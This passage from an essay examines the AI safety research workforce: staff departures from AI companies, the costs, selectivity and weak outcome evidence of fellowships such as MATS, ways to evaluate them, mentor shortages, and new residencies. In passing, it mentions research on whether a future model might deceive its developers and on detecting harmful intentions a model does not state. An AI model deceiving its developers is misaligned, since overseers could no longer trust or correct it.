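This reply is stronger for some kinds of research than for others. About 38% of the safety papers in Silva's study examined the inner workings of models. Outsiders can do this with any model they can download, and many of these researchers probably did. But a danger that appears only in the most capable models may not show up in downloadable ones. Researchers who want to find out whether next year's model deceives its developers, or to change its training if it does, need the cooperation of the company building it. They can get it by working there or through an agreement between the company and an outside institute.

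Both sides also have to consider who would otherwise take the job. If an equally good candidate would have filled it, the researcher who accepts has little effect on how fast AI advances or how safe it is. Defending the job by saying "someone else would do it anyway" therefore gives up most of the case for taking it. The choice matters most for people with rare skills, who could do the most good and the most harm.

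Another defence is that employees can change what a company does. Curi reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, cancelled a $25 million donation to a political group that supports the AI industry after criticism from researchers. Employees also said they had helped to persuade OpenAI to work more closely with state lawmakers. The company later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. It is unclear how much the employees achieved, because executives were also responding to public hostility towards AI, and an OpenAI spokesperson attributed the company's positions to the rapid progress of its technology.

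Elite researchers have influence because they are hard to replace. Companies need them to build better models, and some received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Most safety researchers probably have less bargaining power. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The three accused the company of putting its corporate interests ahead of safety (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026) and said their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

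Others have left by choice. A former OpenAI researcher said in 2024 that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of human-level AI had left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). In February 2026, safety researchers publicly resigned from both OpenAI and Anthropic within a week (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). David Robinson, who had led work on transparency in OpenAI's safety team, left that autumn and argued that AI laboratories should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Pay did not keep Coxon at Anthropic, which he said he left two months before he would have received his first shares (Axios, 2026, *Scoop*).

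Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree that the danger is serious, but Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes their situation as a trap, in which any company that stops alone leaves the lead to whoever is least worried. This argument applies less strongly to one employee, whose resignation would not stop Anthropic. Employees also have to judge whether they can reduce the risk more from inside or outside.

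Some well-informed people resigned after coming to doubt that their employer was the right place for safety work. Their resignations don't show how common such doubts are, because newspapers report departures and seldom mention the people who stay. Not every departure is a loss to the field, since a researcher who leaves a company for a nonprofit or a university may keep working on the same problem. To calculate an exit rate for AI safety, someone would have to find out what everyone who held a safety job in a given year worked on afterwards.

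## What fellowships and residencies add, and where they run short

People who enter AI safety from another field often take an introductory course, try a part-time research project, spend a few months on a full-time fellowship with a mentor, and then look for a job. This training should help if Hill and colleagues are right that newcomers to a field struggle mainly because they lack expertise. Donors have spent at least $70 million on these programmes, according to *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026). Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison between the people it trained and similar people it had turned away.

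### From a first course to a job

Introductory courses are the easiest step. BlueDot Impact, for example, runs courses on strategy for human-level AI and on governing the most advanced models. Someone who wants to try research can then join a programme such as SPAR, where mentors propose part-time projects and people apply to work on them. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026. Engineers who need to learn machine learning methods can attend ARENA, a short bootcamp whose whole curriculum is free online.

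The next step usually means leaving a job or taking a break from a degree. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) gives these details for some of the full-time programmes:

| Programme | Place | Length | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | London | 4–5 weeks | Travel, housing and meals only |
| ERA | Cambridge | 10 weeks | A stipend, plus meals and travel |
| MATS | Berkeley or London | 12 weeks | $1,250 a week |
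| LASR Labs | London | 13 weeks | £15,000 in total |
| Astra | Berkeley | 5 months | $8,400 a month |

These programmes reject most applicants. cleverhack cites acceptance rates of about 20% for part-time remote programmes, 3–10% for selective full-time ones and 1.6% for Anthropic's fellowship. A May 2026 review of talent constraints found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Someone can therefore finish an introductory course and then be rejected from every programme they apply to next.

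These rates are per application, so they understate the chances of someone who applies to several programmes. A person with a 5% chance at each of five fellowships would have a 23% chance of getting into at least one if the decisions were independent. They probably aren't, because a weakness that leads one programme to reject an applicant is likely to lead others to do the same.

### How MATS chooses and trains its fellows

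MATS, which ran its first programme in the winter of 2021–22, is the largest and best known of the technical fellowships. Each fellow does a research project with a mentor, who may work at an AI company, a nonprofit or a government institute. A research manager helps the fellow plan and finish the project. Fellows also attend seminars, share an office and present their results at a closing symposium. Some then stay for another 6 to 12 months.

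In summer 2026 each fellow received $15,000 and a $12,000 computing budget, plus housing, meals and travel, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* advertised $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month. Over three months that comes to $39,000 per fellow before housing and staff, including $24,000 for computing. MATS also began running three cohorts a year that autumn.

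MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows where the summer 2026 applicants dropped out:

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Appeared on at least one mentor's ranked list | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

A language model first screened the applications, then graded the remaining ones against written criteria. In empirical research, the largest track, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. Applicants who passed chose the mentors they wanted to work with, and those mentors ranked them.

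Application grades are a rough guide to how well someone will do. MATS (2026) compared fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. In three cohorts, everything in the application together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. A timed coding test predicted admission well. A randomly chosen successful applicant had outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one at least 70% of the time. But among those admitted, test scores had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings.

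MATS concluded that it should drop the coding test or give it less weight. That may be sensible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because mentors could rate only the people MATS had admitted. Someone who got in despite a poor coding score probably had other strengths, which would hide some of the benefit of coding skill. The ratings are also crude, because mentors who thought well of a fellow tended to give high marks for everything.

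Former fellows value the people they met. In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, a 2024 survey of the first four programmes, 82% said their peers were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of their mentors. The least helpful mentors generally had little time or little mentoring experience. About 63% of respondents had met a research collaborator.

A later survey asked former fellows how MATS had helped their careers. They mentioned better skills most often (32 times), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). MATS concluded that connections and credentials mattered more than skills. The three answers other than skills have 75 mentions together. The distinction matters because learning skills makes someone a better researcher, while a line on a CV may only help them beat another candidate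 who would have done the job equally well. Credentials do save employers time, though, since they have fewer unknown applicants to assess.

### Why 2,000 fellows do not make 2,000 new researchers

The May 2026 review estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships that year. McAleese's 2025 count put the whole field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents. If 80% of the fellows took new jobs in AI safety, the field would gain at least 1,600 people and more than double within a year.

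No estimate of the field's growth comes near that rate; the highest in the previous section was 40% a year. If a field of 1,100 grew by 40% in a year while 13% of its researchers left, as in the sciences whose exit rates are known, it would need about 580 entrants (1,100 × 0.53). That is fewer than one entrant for every three people who finish a fellowship.

Double counting explains part of the gap. A person who completes a SPAR project in spring and a MATS fellowship in summer appears in both programmes' totals. If people who finished a fellowship in 2026 completed an average of 1.5 programmes each, 2,250 completions would represent 1,500 people. Some fellows already worked in the field or were doing a PhD on the subject, so they were not new to it. Applicant totals have the same problem. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants,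 or 26%, had applied before.

McAleese's count of the field is also too low, because it leaves out many academics and company employees who do some safety research. A fellow who returns to university and writes a thesis on alignment may never be counted. MATS had trained 446 fellows by the time it recruited for summer 2026. If 80% of them worked in AI safety, they would number about 360, or a third of McAleese's total. One small organisation may have trained that much of the field, but the total is probably also missing people.

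These corrections shrink the gap but don't show whether it closes. Thomas-Walters suggests finding out whether the field lacks people or jobs by looking at how long vacancies stay open, how often employers readvertise them and how many people apply for each. Nobody has published such figures for AI safety.

### What the 80% figure measures

In *Apply to MATS 9.0*, MATS told applicants that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni were working on AI safety or security and 10% had co-founded an organisation in the field. These rates are high for a 12-week programme, and most fellows evidently do not lose interest.

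The 2024 survey produced a similar figure, 78%, but only 72 people replied, or 46% of those eligible. That implies about 157 alumni, of whom 56 said they worked on alignment. The true share could have been anywhere from 36%, if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, to 90%, if they had all stayed. The 78% included 29% who were doing research independently, some of them on short grants. One respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and was starting to doubt that it was worthwhile. MATS said at the time that it was also looking up where each former fellow worked, which would avoid relying on survey replies.

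Even an accurate retention rate cannot show what the fellowship added. If 80 of 100 fellows stay in AI safety but 60 of them would have entered anyway, the programme added 20 people. If half of those 20 took jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled, the field grew by only 10.

The programme may still have helped the other 60 by getting them started sooner. If each began six months earlier than they would have otherwise, the field gained 30 years of work. If the 10 extra researchers stay for five years, they contribute 50 years. Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, told Thomas-Walters that it mainly aims to speed people up in this way, and that it selects the strongest applicants. He also argued that fellows would presumably have taken a better offer if they had one, since MATS pays modestly and has less prestige than a full-time job. This is good evidence that most fellows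 had no better offer at the time, but it doesn't show whether they would have had one six months later.

MATS has asked fellows what they would have done without it. In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, where fellows could give more than one answer, 24% said they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor and 21% said they might have worked at a technology company on something else. In the 2024 alumni survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, a figure that combines people who were fairly sure with people who were only guessing. Ten per cent thought MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months.

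About 30% of the alumni in that survey would have come without any stipend. Thomas-Walters considers this possibly the most significant finding, because people that keen would probably have entered the field anyway. MATS may be good at choosing such people and then take credit for their later careers. She has a point about motivation, but someone willing to work unpaid can still lack the skills or contacts to get a job, and the fellowship could make a large difference to them.

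Other programmes publish less than MATS. Only two of the 17 in the audit gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, reports that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but does not define the term or explain how it got the figure. AI Safety Camp, whose budget is at most $300,000 a year, was the only programme with a published full assessment by outsiders. The assessors estimated that 5–10% of participants became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of roughly $12,000–30,000 each.

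That estimate also depends partly on what participants reported, but it is more useful than a placement rate because it is meant to exclude people who would have joined the field anyway. Kidd replied that the camp probably commissioned the assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that Coefficient Giving, the main funder of such programmes, has investigated MATS in detail. Coefficient Giving has not published the results, so other donors and programmes cannot learn from them.

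### Comparing applicants near the admission line

A fairer test would compare applicants who were narrowly admitted with those who were narrowly rejected, since the two groups are probably much alike. Most fellowships score every applicant and admit those at the top, so an evaluator could make this comparison. Researchers have used this method, called a regression discontinuity design, to study early-career grants and a programme for start-up companies.

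Thomas-Walters proposes to count how many people on each side of the line are working full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Suppose that 30 of the 40 applicants just above the line are, and 22 of the 40 just below it. The fellowship would appear to have raised the share from 55% to 75%. With so few people, though, the plausible range for the increase would run from about zero to 40 percentage points. With 400 people on each side and the same shares, it would run from about 14 to 26 points. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time and ARENA about 30, so several programmes would have to combine their data.

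The method depends on scores being imprecise near the cutoff, and they seem to be. In one exercise, a senior researcher rated 60 junior AI safety researchers twice, and the second ratings typically differed from the first by more than a point on a ten-point scale. The two who turned out strongest had initially seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

MATS could start a study of its effect with the 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list. Each mentor ranks applicants separately, so the fairest comparison would be between people on the same mentor's list. Waitlisted people who got in later would have to count as admitted. Many of the rest would join another fellowship or get into MATS on a second attempt, so the study would measure what MATS adds beyond the next best programme. It could find a small effect even if fellowships as a whole make a large difference.

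Several people who responded to the audit made a different objection, that a few exceptional fellows may do most of the good. An organiser at ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, said that it runs each course mainly for the best three of about 15 participants. A comparison of applicants near the admission line would never include them. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make more difference to people near the line. Both could be right about different fellows, and even a strong fellow who founded a research organisation might have got a job without MATS but never have met a co-founder. Thomas-Walters's design would help a funder more in deciding whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60 than in deciding whether a programme should exist at all.

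A lottery among the best applicants would give clearer results, and one commenter suggested that MATS try it for a single cohort. Kidd replied that mentors volunteer their time and want to choose whom they work with, and that MATS cannot risk a weaker cohort when human-level AI may be only a few years away. Urgency is a reasonable argument against a lottery, but not against studying past applicants, which would not affect current fellows. The programmes already have the scores and could find many outcomes on LinkedIn. They would need past applicants' permission or another lawful basis for using the data.

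No programme has yet published such a study. ML4Good has come closest. After reading the audit, it published its own impact assessment, including its response rate and full cost per outcome, and said it would aim to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

### Too few people to supervise them

According to the May 2026 review, AI safety is short of experienced researchers who can supervise others, as well as operations staff, people who run training programmes and people who award grants. The field probably lacks these people more than it lacks junior researchers. An organisation with nobody free to supervise has to hire researchers who can already work independently, and a 12-week fellowship cannot bring many people to that level.

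Fellowships add to the demand for supervisors before they add to the supply. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. At that ratio across all programmes, 2,000 fellows a year would need about 1,700 mentors, or more than 800 if each took part twice a year. Even the lower figure is most of the field as McAleese counted it. Many programmes manage with fewer mentors because each supervises a team, but then each participant gets less attention.

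Research managers can take over some of the work by helping junior researchers plan projects and meet deadlines, and they don't have to be outstanding researchers themselves. The May 2026 review found them particularly hard to hire. One reason may be that fellowships select people for research ability and then surround them with others who want to do research, so few fellows plan a career in management.

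Operations has a similar problem. A good head of operations can free a growing organisation to hire several more researchers, but employers want someone who has done the job before and cares about the risks from AI. The review found that employers mostly have to choose between committed juniors and experienced managers with no particular interest in the subject. Generalists also have fewer ways to show that interest, because most fellowships select people for their research skills. In autumn 2026, MATS added a track for founders and people who run field-building programmes. If it works, it could do more for the field than the same number of research places, because each graduate might make it possible for other people to join.

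### Professors, founders and senior engineers

In November 2026, Anthropic opened applications for a residency aimed at people already senior in another technical field, such as professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technology companies and staff-level engineers. Placements last six weeks, three months or six months. The pay is equivalent to $350,000–500,000 a year, so a six-week placement would pay at least $40,000 and a six-month placement up to $250,000. The MATS stipend is equivalent to $65,000 a year.

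Applicants to the residency do not need to know machine learning. Each resident gets a mentor, a computing budget and time to study. Anthropic argues that as AI models improve, good research depends more on choosing and planning the right projects, and that senior people in other quantitative subjects often already have the judgement to do this. If models can do more of the coding and routine analysis, a field may well need fewer beginners for that work and more people who can choose research questions.

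The design reduces several barriers that keep established researchers in their current fields. A professor can take a short placement without resigning, much as physicists could try phage research for one summer. The high pay makes up for lost income, and the study time helps newcomers catch up. However, six weeks is very little time to learn a new field, and money does not solve the problem of who will supervise a professor's graduate students.

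The Residency is meant to increase the supply of experienced researchers, but it also takes up some of their time, because every resident needs guidance from one at Anthropic. The field gains supervisors only if enough residents stay in it and take on juniors of their own. Residents will also work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined, which gives them limited opportunity to use the judgement that Anthropic hopes to recruit. Anthropic says residents may continue their work there or elsewhere, and those who stay at Anthropic will raise the same doubts as other safety researchers at companies that build advanced AI.

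Applications closed on 22 November 2026, so the programme has no results yet. It is modelled on the Anthropic Fellows Program, which has taken more than 200 people since early 2025. Anthropic reports that over 65% of them have published work from their fellowship. That record shows newcomers can produce research quickly with good mentors and computers. Most of those fellows were not giving up a professorship or a company, so the record is weak evidence of whether a professor will stay.

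MATS now offers residencies of 6 to 24 months to up to 30 people a year. Residents earn $155,000–285,000 a year and pursue their own research agendas. Anthropic advertises four-month *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* posts, paying $100,000–167,000, for experts in philosophy, law, economics, policy and cognitive science. These fellows will test and improve how well Anthropic's models reason in their subjects. Some of that work may make AI safer, but some will mainly make it more capable, so counting all of these experts as recruits to AI safety would be a mistake.

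### Who chooses the topics

Mentors strongly influence what newcomers study. They propose most of the projects, choose who works on them and later write references. MATS found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation helped an applicant more than any other kind, so people who already have contacts in the field have an advantage. This could reinforce the insularity critics have complained about.

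Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026) collects the projects and mentors on offer at MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and sorts them by theme. Garg had been applying for AI safety research jobs, mostly without success, and saw each project as a senior researcher's bet on what the next generation should learn. Such a list is a good guide to what mentors want but a weaker one to what fellows would have chosen for themselves. It also counts a project with one place the same as a project with five.

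Before mentors assessed them, 76% of applicants to the summer 2026 MATS program said they were interested in empirical research. Among those who received offers, the share was 85%. Selection therefore shifted the cohort further towards a subject that already interested most applicants. Mentors' influence may be larger than this nine-point difference, because applicants know which mentors are available and have good reason to express an interest in their work. The comparison is rough because applicants could choose several tracks and empirical researchers may have been better qualified.

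Concentrating fellows on a few topics has some advantages. Fellows who share methods can check and extend one another's results, as the phage researchers did once they had agreed to study the same seven viruses. A newcomer also learns faster from someone who knows the topic well, and mentors may have good reasons for thinking some problems matter more. But many fellows could train for the same work shortly before their mentors change their minds about which problems matter.

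Research priorities can change quickly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction over the previous year. The team had mainly been trying to understand neural networks completely by breaking them down into parts. It now gives more attention to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting harmful intentions that a model does not put into words. A fellow who spent 2025 learning to break networks into parts would still know how to examine the inside of a model, but might find fewer people hiring for the original project.

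Programmes can offset some of this by choosing a wider range of mentors. Kidd says that MATS picks several mentors in each round to add variety, and uses their fellows' results when it chooses mentors again. SPAR's list for spring 2026 ranged from detecting deception inside a model to regulating companies that make synthetic DNA. Neither example shows whether fellows end up with more varied interests than they would have had otherwise. A programme could find out by recording what applicants want to work on before they see the list of mentors, then comparing the topics that admitted applicants later work on with those of applicants it narrowly rejected.
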